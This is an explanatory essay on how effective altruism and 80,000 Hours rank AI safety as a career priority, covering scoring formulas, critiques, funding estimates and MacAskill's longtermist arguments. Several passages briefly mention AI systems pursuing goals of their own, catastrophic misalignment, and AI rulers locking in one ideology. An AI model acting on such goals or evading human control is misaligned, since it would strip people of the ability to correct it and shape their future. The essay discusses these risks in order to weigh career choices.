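# How effective altruism's career advice is applied to AI safety work

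## Effective altruism's career advice and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about how to do the most good with limited time and money. It took shape at Oxford University around 2010, with the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord among its founders. It drew heavily on Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher who wrote on global poverty and the treatment of animals. Its early followers mostly asked where to give money, and the question of which job to take came soon after.

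Most of EA's career advice comes from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in 2011. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation publishes a website, a career guide, a podcast and documentary-style videos. It also runs a job board and advises people one to one, and its headhunters introduce candidates to hiring managers. 80,000 Hours aims these services at English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are "unusually high in ability" and willing to think impartially about whom to help. It chose this audience on the assumption that a small share of people will account for much of the good that careers do in the most important fields.

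Unlike ordinary careers guidance, the advice takes into account how much one extra person adds to a field. The workers in a field of 100,000 have usually done its easiest and most valuable tasks already, so a newcomer adds less there than in a comparable field of 100. The advice also considers counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a hospital hires a doctor who will treat 1,000 patients a year, and the runner-up would have treated 950. The doctor's counterfactual impact in that post is 50 patients a year, not counting what the two would have done elsewhere.

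When results are uncertain, EA writers compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1% chance of helping 50,000 people and a 99% chance of helping no one has an expected value of 500 people helped, so it ranks above a project certain to help 400. 80,000 Hours recommends thinking this way but does not take the calculations literally. This caution matters for AI safety work (jobs meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI), where both the probabilities and the stakes are guesses.

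Earning to give, an early and well-known piece of EA career advice, combines these ideas. It means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. GiveWell, a nonprofit that assesses charities, has identified some that can save a child's life for about $3,000, so a banker who donates $30,000 a year might save ten children a year. The bank would have filled the job anyway, but probably with someone who kept the money.

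### How AI came to the top of the list

80,000 Hours uses separate criteria to choose which problem to work on: how large it is, how few people and how little money already go to it, and how much progress extra effort would make. Its answer has changed several times, as Todd recounts in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*.

Global health was the first focus, in 2009, before the organisation existed. The world's poorest 800 million people live on about $1,000 a year, and Todd estimates that resources do about 20 times as much good for them as for poor people in rich countries. Health treatments also vary enormously in cost-effectiveness, and choosing the best ones may multiply the benefit by another five. Multiplying these factors gives the hundredfold advantage that first drew Todd and others away from problems at home.

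The group reasoned that if switching problems once could do that much good, switching again might do more, so it turned next to factory farming. By Todd's count, around a trillion animals die in factory farming each year, while philanthropic work to end it receives about $400 million a year. One campaign spent around $85 million over ten years persuading companies to give up caged eggs, and has so far spared about a billion chickens from cages at less than nine cents a bird.

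Future generations seemed a larger and still more neglected group. They cannot vote or buy anything, and there may be vastly more of them than there are people alive today. This reasoning underlies longtermism, the view that improving their prospects is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermism directed attention to existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Todd's group judged that climate change would do great damage but was unlikely to end civilisation, and that engineered pandemics were potentially more destructive and received less than a tenth as much investment. 80,000 Hours was writing about catastrophic pandemics by 2014.

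The organisation ranked AI first in 2016. That year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected, and many researchers began to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes. The organisation reasoned that machines more capable than people would change history on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and that hardly anyone was working on the dangers. Even now, Todd estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and keeping them in check).

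Todd presents this as one continuous search, and the group did keep looking for bigger problems that fewer people were working on, but the evidence it relied on changed a lot. In global health, it could get costs and benefits from randomised trials, although even there mistakes in the original analysis had inflated the top result. The 2016 case for AI had no such measurements. It depended on a forecast about a technology that did not yet exist, and on a judgement that people could do something useful about it in advance.

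### The decision to concentrate on AGI

For nine years 80,000 Hours ranked AI first on its list of problems while continuing to research many others. In March 2025 it announced on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that it would focus its proactive effort on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people do. Its staff thought it plausible that AI companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so there was still a chance to influence them. The organisation also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well while covering everything else.

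80,000 Hours would keep its old articles online but display them less prominently. Its job board would still list other work but set a higher bar for it, and the organisation would do "little to no investigation" of careers in problems unrelated to AI. It would judge new material by how much it would help AI go better, so it could still cover subjects such as biosecurity, where AI makes an existing danger worse. It added that it still did not think everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

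In early 2026, 80,000 Hours staff replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade" in the version of *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on the organisation's own site. They now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and give neither period more than a 50% chance. This somewhat weakens the case for hurry, though the original announcement had called AGI by 2030 plausible and "far from guaranteed".

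A strategy document of May 2026 sets out the premises in full. 80,000 Hours counts the wellbeing of all beings impartially, wherever they live and whatever they are made of, and over the long term. It judges actions by their expected effects, holds that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things anyone can do, and declines to break common-sense moral rules in pursuit of these aims. To this it adds claims of fact:

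- AI able to do most economically valuable cognitive work will probably exist by 2040, and perhaps much sooner.
- Such systems could change the world faster than people can prepare for, by making coups and extremely powerful weapons easier or by pursuing goals of their own.
- The result could be extinction, or the loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.
- Only a few thousand people work on the problem, and laws and institutions are still open to influence.

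According to a footnote, 2040 is not the organisation's current forecast. The organisation chose a conservative date so that the document would not become outdated.

80,000 Hours also describes itself in the document as "cause-neutral", meaning that its work would change if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. There is no reason to doubt that intention, but an organisation that has nearly stopped studying careers in other fields is less likely to notice when one of those fields has become the better choice, and will depend on other people's research to find out.

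### The dispute over the shift

*The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, takes that worry further. It argues that comparing problems was the core of EA, and that 80,000 Hours was now "effectively saying the analysis is done". Someone with a gift for animal advocacy might do more good there, and a flaw in the case for AI might go unnoticed if nobody is still comparing problems. The essay's larger fear is that organisations will lose sight of existential risk as they soften their message to win the talent and influence they intend to use against it later. The evidence is thin, consisting of a partly fictionalised retreat and conversations with graduates of an introductory AI safety course who seemed not to know that existential risk was a concern.

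Arden Koehler, who runs the organisation's web programme, shared several of the worries but thought the essay misdescribed the shift. Koehler replied that every organisation has to aim at some proxy for doing good, and that this one had replaced career changes in general with help with AGI. Koehler also said the analysis was continuing. The chief executive, Niel Bowerman, had recently spent several weeks on which AI issues deserve priority, comparing coups carried out with AI, catastrophic misalignment and the welfare of digital minds. Koehler's team also wanted readers to learn EA's habits of thought, because otherwise they might take any job with "AI safety" in the title, and accepted that the site would lose some readers as a result. This reply answers the charge that thinking has stopped better than the charge about comparison across problems, since all of Koehler's examples lie within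 AI.

Other readers objected to how the change was announced. One, who had moved from clinical medicine towards biosecurity with the help of 80,000 Hours' coaching, complained that the organisation had neither consulted nor warned people, even though the movement prizes openness. This reader argued that notice would have given other advice services time to prepare and university groups time to find new introductory material. Another forum member replied that influential people in EA had long favoured AI, that the announcement only made this official, and that blunt honesty made it easier for young people to form their own view. The critic was partly persuaded. 80,000 Hours said it had published the strategy so that others could assess it and plan around it.

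The most concrete objection concerns how people enter EA. Commenting on the 80,000 Hours announcement, Rocky argued that newer and smaller projects could not quickly replace a careers service that had spent thirteen years improving and earning trust, and that the AI work should have gone to a sister organisation under its own name. Even if AGI were five years away, Rocky wrote, the world would need specialists in nuclear and biological risk doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. A staff member replied that the organisation had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that the main question was what to do with its existing staff and site, which did not convey the urgency they felt. The staff member conceded that a narrower focus might lose the traditional audience and could even reduce the organisation's effect on AI. Koehler guessed that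 its contribution to EA's growth would fall at least slightly.

### Effective altruism as a recruiting channel

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey by a funder of such programmes, which asked people to name, unprompted, the four most important influences on their career path. University groups appeared in 25% of the answers and 80,000 Hours in 20%. The answers rely on people's recollections, and the funder has an interest in the result, but 20% is a large share for a single organisation.

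Some in the movement distrust career advice that is so effective at moving people into high-impact jobs. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* concedes that steering newcomers straight into these jobs probably helps in the near term. But it argues that this fills organisations with people who never learned to judge the reasoning for themselves and will struggle to revise it when circumstances change. The essay recommends that newcomers master the method of comparing problems before anyone encourages them to switch fields.

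Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, examined the channel from outside in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was giving large sums to EA causes through the FTX Future Fund. They studied four places where the field forms its members and its ideas: career advising and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Within this community, recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student reads the same few books as everyone else, finds the forums, takes a job in the field, and then writes or funds what the next student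 will read. Members also bring their assumptions into the technology companies, universities and policy organisations where they work.

One such assumption is about what "safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that people often define the field as dealing mainly or only with catastrophic harm from future systems, quoting Ahmed's group as an example. A newcomer who learns this definition has already accepted part of the ranking.

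Ahmed has gone further in interviews than in the paper's abstract, telling the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that so much money now goes to AI safety that 80,000 Hours can no longer call it neglected. Ahmed also cited the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes a "public" EA of widely appealing causes, such as animal welfare, from a "core" EA concerned with AI and more contestable ideas, which the public one covertly promotes. That charge may or may not have been accurate in the past, but it has fit 80,000 Hours poorly since 2025, when the organisation made AI the prominent focus of everything it does. Most of the people Ahmed spoke to were earnest, and not all of them considered themselves effective altruists or longtermists, which suggests the movement is not uniform.

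The study has its own limits. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue in which it appeared, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the contributors shared a critical interest in power and had reviewed one another's papers. Describing how a belief spreads also doesn't show whether it is true, because people persuaded by a good argument will also read the same books and hire one another.

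Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cites Ahmed's group but sees a broader community. Frazier argues that critics cannot easily dismiss it as insular, because its members come from many countries and disciplines, and some of them build AI for a living and would lose from strict regulation. The point about members who would lose from regulation is fair, but the international reach is weaker evidence. Frazier traces that reach partly to EA chapters around the world, and chapters of one movement can share the same outlook wherever they are.

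*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes to guard against a monoculture by requiring researchers to document their claims and share their materials publicly, so that outsiders could check and challenge their work. The community now relies on trust and reputation instead. These rules would help with published research but would do little about private advising calls or reading groups in a student's first term, where many people first hear that AI is the problem to work on.

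## Ranking problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good one more person would do by working on each. Nobody can measure that directly for a problem like AI risk, so the organisation splits it into its usual criteria, which may be easier to estimate: scale (a problem's size), neglectedness (how little effort already goes to it) and tractability, or solvability. Tractability has an exact definition here, as the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the effort. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, devised the original framework. In 2017 80,000 Hours gave it a mathematical form, with help from Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

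> good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The brackets stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "Share of problem solved" and "proportional increase in effort" each appear at the bottom of one fraction and the top of the next, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra person.

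Suppose a disease causes the loss of a million years of healthy life each year, 200 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 5% of the problem. One extra person increases the effort by 0.5%. If results rise in proportion to effort, that person solves 0.5% of 5%, or 0.025% of the problem, which saves 250 years of healthy life each year.

### The scores

Problems differ so widely in size and funding that 80,000 Hours scores them logarithmically, as seismologists do earthquakes. Two extra points mean a factor of ten, four points a factor of 100, and one point a factor of about three. Adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. These are the main columns of its rubric:

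| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk if solved | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Neglectedness: spending per year | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | | |
| 14 | 1% | | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | 1 or fewer | $100,000 or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 | $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001% | 100 | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
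| 2 | 0.000001% | 100,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 1 million | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Scale can also be measured by gains in health or income. A problem whose solution would save a billion years of healthy life annually scores 14, the same as one whose solution would cut extinction risk by 1%. 80,000 Hours calls such comparisons extremely uncertain, and they depend heavily on how much weight one gives to future people. The rubric also includes up to four points for personal fit, which matter only when a particular person is choosing a problem to work on.

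If staff and spending give different neglectedness scores, the guidance is to use the lower one, because that measure captures most of the resources. Its example is a problem with 1,000 staff and $10 billion a year in spending, and it scores the spending as 4. But the table gives 2 for that amount, and only the table's score fits the rule that two points mean a factor of ten.

### The AI case in numbers

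Suppose that solving the AI problem would remove a 10% existential risk (16 points), that 100 people work on it (8), and that doubling their number would solve 1% of it (4). The total is 28. Multiplying gives the same result. One extra person adds 1% to the workforce and so solves 0.01% of the problem, which cuts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. If such a catastrophe killed everyone alive, that reduction would save 80,000 lives in expectation.

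With 1,000 people already at work, the total score falls to 26, the cut in risk to 0.0001% and the expected lives saved to 8,000. Counting the roughly $1 billion spent each year instead of staff gives a score of 24, a 0.00001% cut in risk and 800 expected lives saved. The results differ because the rubric treats one worker as equivalent to $100,000 a year, while $1 billion shared among 1,000 people is $1 million each.

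The 10% and the 1% are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. They match an older 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk, which the organisation quoted in reply to OmariZi, an EA Forum user puzzled by its rankings. That profile estimated the risk of a severe, even existential catastrophe at about 10% over 100 years and funding at about $100 million a year. It also estimated that doubling the effort would "reduce the most serious risks by around 1%". The scores for these figures add up to 26 if the quoted phrase means a hundredth of the risk, which is the most natural reading. If it means one percentage point out of the ten, solvability scores 6 and the total is 28.

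In a later profile for 80,000 Hours, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton (2022) kept the 10% figure but noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%. Hilton called the problem "moderately tractable" and gave no number in the summary.

In a footnote to the current 80,000 Hours guide, Todd makes a simpler estimate, finding it plausible that 10,000 determined people could together lower the risk by one percentage point. That would save at least 80 million lives in expectation, or 8,000 per person, perhaps 20 times what someone could save over a career by earning to give for global health. The illustrative inputs give a smaller reduction. Growing from 1,000 people to 10,000 takes about 3.3 doublings, which would remove 3.3% of a 10% risk, or a third of a percentage point. The two estimates differ by about a factor of three, which is reasonably consistent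 for rough guesses, but both depend on someone's sense of what a larger field could achieve.

### How large the field is

Hilton estimated in 2022 that around 300 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. About two-thirds did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy and advocacy. Hilton took staff lists from the AI Watch database and judged what proportion of each organisation's employees did this work. Hilton excluded people still training for the field and colleagues at 80,000 Hours. Spending on this work in 2020 was around $50 million.

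80,000 Hours supports Todd's figure of around 1,000 with a 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, so the figure is broader than "alignment and control" suggests. The few thousand people in the May 2026 strategy document work on AI risk more generally. The guide's figure of $1 billion a year is deliberately high and meant only as an order of magnitude.

These estimates use different definitions, so they do not give a reliable growth rate. Taken at face value, the rise from 300 people to 1,000 lowers the problem's neglectedness score by about one point, and the rise from $50 million to $1 billion lowers it by about 2.6. Shazeda Ahmed's complaint that AI safety has too much money to count as neglected is therefore stronger when neglectedness is measured by funding than by staff. A thousand people is still very few compared with the millions who work on climate change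 or global health, and 80,000 Hours estimates that only tens of people focus directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power.

### The Anthropic pledges

Funding may soon grow much faster. Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI models, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and its owners have promised much of their stock to charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three channels:

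- The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company's matching shares would add roughly $53 billion, both valued at $95 a share.
- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

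Excluding the founders' pledges, the total was about $144 billion at the 23 November share price, down from $156 billion a few days earlier. The fund has no timetable for paying out. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year from the sale. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts for future giving with no annual payout requirement.

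Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, but even a small share would matter. If a tenth of the $144 billion reached the field over ten years, annual funding would rise from about $1 billion to $2.4 billion. The neglectedness score for money would fall from 4 to 3.2, and if returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar would do about 40% as much good as before. Anthropic has already given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which is nearly as much as Hilton thought the whole field spent in 2020.

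The number of trained people will not rise as quickly. Hilton attributed the field's small size to a shortage of mentors, since it had barely existed ten years earlier and few senior people could train newcomers. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If money arrives before the people who can use it, an extra donation is worth less and an extra capable worker may be worth more. The rule of taking the lower neglectedness score hides this, because it would make the field look most crowded just when its employers were shortest of staff. Someone comparing a job in AI safety with earning to give would do better to score people and money separately.

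The new money may also make other problems less neglected. Pollard reports that nonprofits working on poverty and animal welfare are preparing for donations too, and that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected more funding for such work. AI safety could therefore become much better funded without falling in the ranking.

### How far the method can be trusted

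The formula is an indirect way to estimate how much good extra effort will do. Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation Frameworks*, argued that people usually choose between interventions, such as handing out deworming tablets or lobbying for an immigration bill, rather than between whole problems, and that they should estimate an intervention's effect directly where they can. John Halstead, then at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, argued that anyone who knows all three terms, as 80,000 Hours defines them, already knows the cost-effectiveness, so measuring neglectedness separately may be wasted work. Halstead cited an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence system would save lives at $2.50 each, which can be calculated without knowing what others spend on asteroids. Halstead still thought the framework useful for a rough first look, but wanted high-stakes decisions to depend on specific arguments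 about questions such as whether technical AI safety research can make progress at all.

80,000 Hours largely agrees about cases with a track record. In a reply to Dickens, someone from the organisation recommended direct estimates for established interventions and the broader framework for new fields. They added that donors fund organisations, which can change their projects and find better, related ones, and that what people learn within a field accumulates. Both points apply even more to careers, since a researcher who joins the field at 25 will probably work on things at 35 that nobody has yet proposed. This defence supports using the framework to choose a field, but it doesn't help much with choosing a job within one.

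A narrowly defined problem usually looks more pressing than a broad one. 80,000 Hours concedes that malaria will seem more pressing than global health, and that a motivated person could exploit this. In principle, the choice of boundary should not matter if scale and neglectedness are measured for the same problem, because a smaller problem's lower scale score offsets its smaller workforce. The AI estimates, however, cover different problems. The 10% risk of existential catastrophe includes misuse and seizures of power as well as loss of control, while the count of 1,000 workers covers mainly alignment and control. Dividing the whole risk among part of the workforce makes each person look too effective. Counting 3,000 people instead lowers the total score from 26 to about 25.

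The method works best if each doubling of effort solves about the same share of a problem. Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* that, under this assumption, tractability should vary by a factor of about 100, much less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose a doubling solves 10% of a typical problem. A problem ten times easier would be finished after one doubling. Solving 10% of a problem ten times harder would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, and Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. The illustrative figure for AI, 1% per doubling, is at the bottom of this range.

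The assumption is a reasonable default for someone who knows little about a problem, but it fails in many cases. Clearing a pile of rubbish costs about the same per load from start to finish. A commenter on Kwa's essay gave the example of a COVID vaccine. Raising funding from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could supply billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Another reader, responding to the 80,000 Hours announcement of the new formula, described a drug that costs $1 billion to create. With $10 million committed, doubling the funding adds 1% of the cost. With $100 million committed, it adds 10%, so the drug appears ten times more solvable. The fall in neglectedness exactly cancels this rise, so the total stays correct, but neither score means much alone.

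*Against neglectedness* proposes using a project's own history to estimate how fast its returns diminish, instead of assuming a curve. AI safety would be a good candidate because it has perhaps twenty times the money it had in 2020, but no one can say what share of the problem that money has solved.

Kwa's range also excludes problems that nobody knows how to attack, and some specialists put AI alignment among them. A commenter quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, as saying of its view: "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". If MIRI was right, 1% is far too high. 80,000 Hours takes a middle position, arguing that many concrete projects would each help a little and could together reduce the risk a lot. This disagreement about tractability affects the score more than any dispute over headcounts,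 and the formula does not resolve it.

The rubric also has no score for work that makes things worse. A reader of Hilton's profile worried that making AI systems more robust and easier to interpret would also make them easier to sell, which would speed up their deployment. Arden Koehler replied that people who aim at a goal will generally move things towards it, even if they sometimes do the opposite by mistake. Koehler granted that the difficulty of knowing what works makes the problem less tractable, but not enough to rule out a career in it.

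Neglect makes a problem more promising for a newcomer only if others ignored it for bad reasons. Another commenter on Kwa's essay had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations to fund, which partly explained the neglect. The guide notes that the largest and most neglected problems tend to be harder to solve. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of an AI takeover to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", and on that view it made sense for few people to work on the problem. That explanation is much weaker now that leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The difficulty of the research could still deter capable people.

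Because the three terms are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each term is ten times too high, the product is a thousand times too high. Ranking makes this worse, because the problem at the top of a list is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. 80,000 Hours says it does not believe the 10,000-fold differences that its scores sometimes produce, and it tempers them with common sense and other evidence. Its claim that work on AI is plausibly 100 times as effective as work on the best global health interventions is a judgement of this kind. If the two problems were equal in scale and returns were logarithmic, AI having 1% as much funding as global health would alone give a factor of 100. Todd then weighed AI's greater scale against its lower tractability and the tendency of extreme estimates to be wrong, and settled on 100.

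The organisation is reasonably confident in ranking one problem above another when they differ by four points or more, and treats any smaller gap as a close call. Its comparison of AI with factory farming depends heavily on the inputs. In the reply to OmariZi, it estimated that ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by 0.01% to 0.1%, or 10 to 12 points, and rated the two problems as similarly solvable. With current funding of about $400 million a year for factory farming and $1 billion for AI, AI leads by three to five points. If the risk from AI is 0.5% instead of 10%, as some of the experts Hilton mentions believe, the lead falls to between 0.6 and 2.6 points, a close call under the organisation's rule.

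## Longtermism, and whether the case for AI safety work needs it

Much of AI's high score comes from the risk of extinction, and how bad extinction would be depends on whether future people count. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and several interviews about it, MacAskill argued that they do. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, he based the argument on three premises: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people today can affect their lives.

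To support the first premise, MacAskill imagines a hiker who drops glass on a trail. If someone will cut themselves on it in 100 years, the hiker still has a reason to pick it up, even though that person has not been born yet.

The example concerns harm to people who will exist anyway. Preventing extinction is different because it allows new people to exist, and many people think nobody loses anything by never existing. MacAskill replies that it would plainly be wrong to create a child who will live ten years in extreme pain. If a life of suffering is a reason against creating someone, he argues, a wonderful life should be a reason in favour. One can accept the first claim without the second, and he calls the subject one of the hardest areas of moral philosophy. Someone who rejects his view can still want future people to have better lives, but will think extinction involves much less loss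 beyond the deaths of those alive at the time.

The second premise depends on how long humanity might last. Our species is about 300,000 years old. MacAskill estimates that if it survives as long as a typical mammal species, there will be about 1,000 future people for every person now alive. In its simplified example, 80,000 Hours uses a longer span of 100 million years, which would hold a million future generations at one per century.

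Counting future generations greatly enlarges the scale term. For people now alive, a nuclear war that kills everyone is only about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of them and lets civilisation recover. If a million more generations would have followed, counting them makes it about a million times worse. In the organisation's scoring, a factor of a million is worth 12 points, three times the gap it treats as a clear lead.

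The rubric itself uses a far more cautious valuation, equating a 1% cut in extinction risk with a billion years of healthy life gained annually. The cut would save 80 million present people in expectation, or about three billion years of life at 40 years each. If the annual gains lasted a century, they would total 100 billion years, so the rubric would value the cut at about 30 times its worth to people now alive, far less than a million times.

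MacAskill is also cautious in public. He defends longtermism as the view that protecting future generations is one key priority among several. He is less willing to defend "strong longtermism", the claim that it matters most. He guesses that society spends 0.1% of its resources on protecting future generations and says he would be very happy with 1%.

For the third premise, he names two ways to affect the distant future: preventing extinction or permanent collapse, and improving the values that guide later societies. He also looked for technologies that became fixed by historical accident, such as the QWERTY keyboard, and found almost no plausible cases.

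### MacAskill's 2022 interview with Dwarkesh Patel

The difference between technology and values is also the main theme of *Will MacAskill* (2022), an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The interview is more about longtermism and history than career advice, but Patel asks which careers have the highest counterfactual impact, and whether the answer is moral philosophy.

Scientists can bring a discovery forward, but usually by a modest amount. Without Einstein, others would soon have found special relativity, and general relativity perhaps decades later. MacAskill says the people whose influence lasts much longer are "not quite moral philosophers", "although there are some examples." He names Marx and Engels, religious founders such as Jesus, Mohammed and Confucius, and moral activists.

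His reason is that strong incentives push societies towards the same technologies. If only one of thousands of societies is growing, it eventually becomes almost the whole world economy. An invention could once be delayed for a very long time. Semaphore, for example, came thousands of years after people could have built it. But he finds it hard to name a technology invented since the Industrial Revolution that would not have arrived within decades anyway.

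MacAskill's main example is Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist behind the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution. People sometimes credit Borlaug with saving a billion lives. MacAskill thinks others would have made similar advances shortly afterwards, so Borlaug's work saved perhaps tens of millions, which is still an extraordinary achievement.

No comparable pressure selects for good values. MacAskill says that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today might be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He thinks good arguments pull societies towards better values, but only weakly. He also thinks Marx's ideas will not shape the long-term future but could have, because a victorious communist world government might have used life extension or AI to keep its ideology in place permanently.

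This is a weak basis for choosing a career. Marx, Jesus and Confucius are rare successes among the many people who tried to change the world's values, and a student cannot know which group they will join. Influence can also be harmful, as MacAskill's use of Marx shows. The point about technology does not count against AI safety research either. Someone else might well discover the same safety technique ten years later, but that would be no help if dangerous systems had arrived in the meantime.

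MacAskill thinks values are unusually open to change now, because people with very different moral views can argue with one another across the world. He fears this could end. AI rulers would not die, and if they served a single global ideology they would have no competitors, so little would remain to change their values. He says settlements in different solar systems would be hard to conquer and could keep different values for a very long time, but he worries that one ideology will take control before such settlements exist. He does not think this is very likely in our lifetimes, but his impression is that the chance is "10% or something".

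He is pessimistic about giving future people a formal voice in government. He describes an assembly chosen by lot, whose members' pensions would depend on how a panel judged their decisions 30 years later, but doubts it would work. He prefers narrow measures such as compulsory liability insurance for dangerous biology laboratories.

Patel then points out that moral change has often taken a century or more, and asks whether longtermists have that long. MacAskill replies that some people he respects expect AGI to bring extremely rapid technological progress within 10 to 20 years. If there are only ten years left, he says, "don't broadly try and promote better values". But he also gives substantial weight to slower scenarios, where a movement growing at 30% a year, his rough figure for EA, could achieve a lot. At that rate it would be 14 times as large after ten years and 190 times after twenty.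 His advice for the ten-year case is sensible for efforts to persuade the general public. But influencing the few people who decide what values an AI system has could still make a difference within ten years, and MacAskill later took up that work.

### Whether the long run can be a target

MacAskill also describes an objection that he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen and to Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. They hold that the distant effects of an action are too hard to predict for anyone to aim at them, and that it would be better to do more of what has reliably done good in the past, such as technological progress and economic growth.

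He admits he has no conclusive answer. His first piece of evidence is that people in EA were worrying about pandemics years before COVID-19 and took the virus seriously in January 2020, when official institutions did not. His second is that some technological trends are steady. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had held for decades, and he expected AI models to keep getting larger and more powerful.

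That last forecast has come true, and faster than most people expected. But Cowen and Collison could accept all these forecasts and still object. People can know that AI will become powerful without knowing whether a particular research project or law will make the outcome better a century later. The pandemic warnings were also about months and years, which are much easier to forecast.

MacAskill gives a historical example that supports both sides. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher John Stuart Mill and other early utilitarians worried that Britain would run out of coal and leave its descendants poor. They badly underestimated the world's reserves and did not foresee that innovation would provide substitutes. Mill was also the first British MP to promote women's suffrage, a cause that still looks right today. MacAskill cautiously takes this as a reason to promote good values. But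 it is a single example, and it would favour the slow work that he thinks makes little sense if AGI is ten years away. Preventing an AI catastrophe is more like saving coal, since it depends on a forecast about a particular resource or technology, but the AI forecast covers a decade or two, so people will soon find out whether it was wrong.

He says it may take a thousand years to learn who is right, but that suggestive evidence could come sooner. If longtermists make specific forecasts about AI or biotechnology and then clearly reduce the risks, that would favour his approach. If people who make no such forecasts keep producing things that ten years later turn out to be good for the long term, that would favour Cowen and Collison.

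Cowen put the case to MacAskill in the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022). He argued that growth also makes people safer, because countries with poor growth records lack the institutions to fight off a serious threat. He added that nobody can predict foreign policy even two years ahead. MacAskill replied that growth must level off eventually. If the economy grew 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce many times today's world output for every atom within 10,000 light years. On his view, faster growth mostly brings forward wealth that would have come anyway, while extinction is permanent.

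This is a good answer to the claim that growth matters in itself, but it doesn't address Cowen's point about institutions, on which MacAskill conceded a good deal. He thought it "maybe even more likely than not" that people in a hundred years would regard today's concern with AI and bioweapons as he regards Mill's concern with coal. He also accepted that, beyond some point, longtermists should simply support things with a good record, such as democracy, innovation and trust.

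### The case from people alive today

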